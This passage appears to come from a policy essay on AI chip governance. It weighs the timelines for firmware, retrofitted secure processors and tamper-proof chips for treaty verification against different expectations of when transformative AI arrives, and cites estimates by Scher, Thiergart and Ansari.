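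A treaty needs a different mix, because firmware gives rivals little assurance and the most tamper-proof chips might not ship until 2030 to 2034. Scher and Thiergart, who are more optimistic than most about the hardware, estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that more secure new chips would make up most of the installed base in two to five years. If work began in January 2027, the retrofits would be ready between January 2028 and January 2030, and the new chips would become the majority between January 2029 and January 2032.

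For a treaty, someone who expects transformative AI early would rely mainly on inspections and on switching off chips that inspectors can't check. Someone who expects it somewhat later would add retrofits, and someone who expects it later still would also pay for research on tamper-proof chips. All three would want governments to start tracking existing chips and the supply chain now. Scher and Thiergart list both among the measures that need substantial work in advance.

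Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then adding bilateral agreements and finally a multilateral treaty. Nuclear arms control developed in a similar order. By Ansari's estimates, even a treaty started now would come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2031. Ansari still wants governments to begin agreeing on chip registries and hardware security specifications immediately.

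Believing that transformative AI will come late is still a poor reason to delay the feature. If designers started in January 2032 and took the same 30 months, the chips would ship in mid-2034 and coverage would reach 87.5% at the end of 2036. But by then a few firms might no longer dominate chipmaking, and if only 60% of new chips had the feature, coverage would be 52.5%. If transformative AI instead arrived in 2031, before the work had begun, the feature would do nothing.
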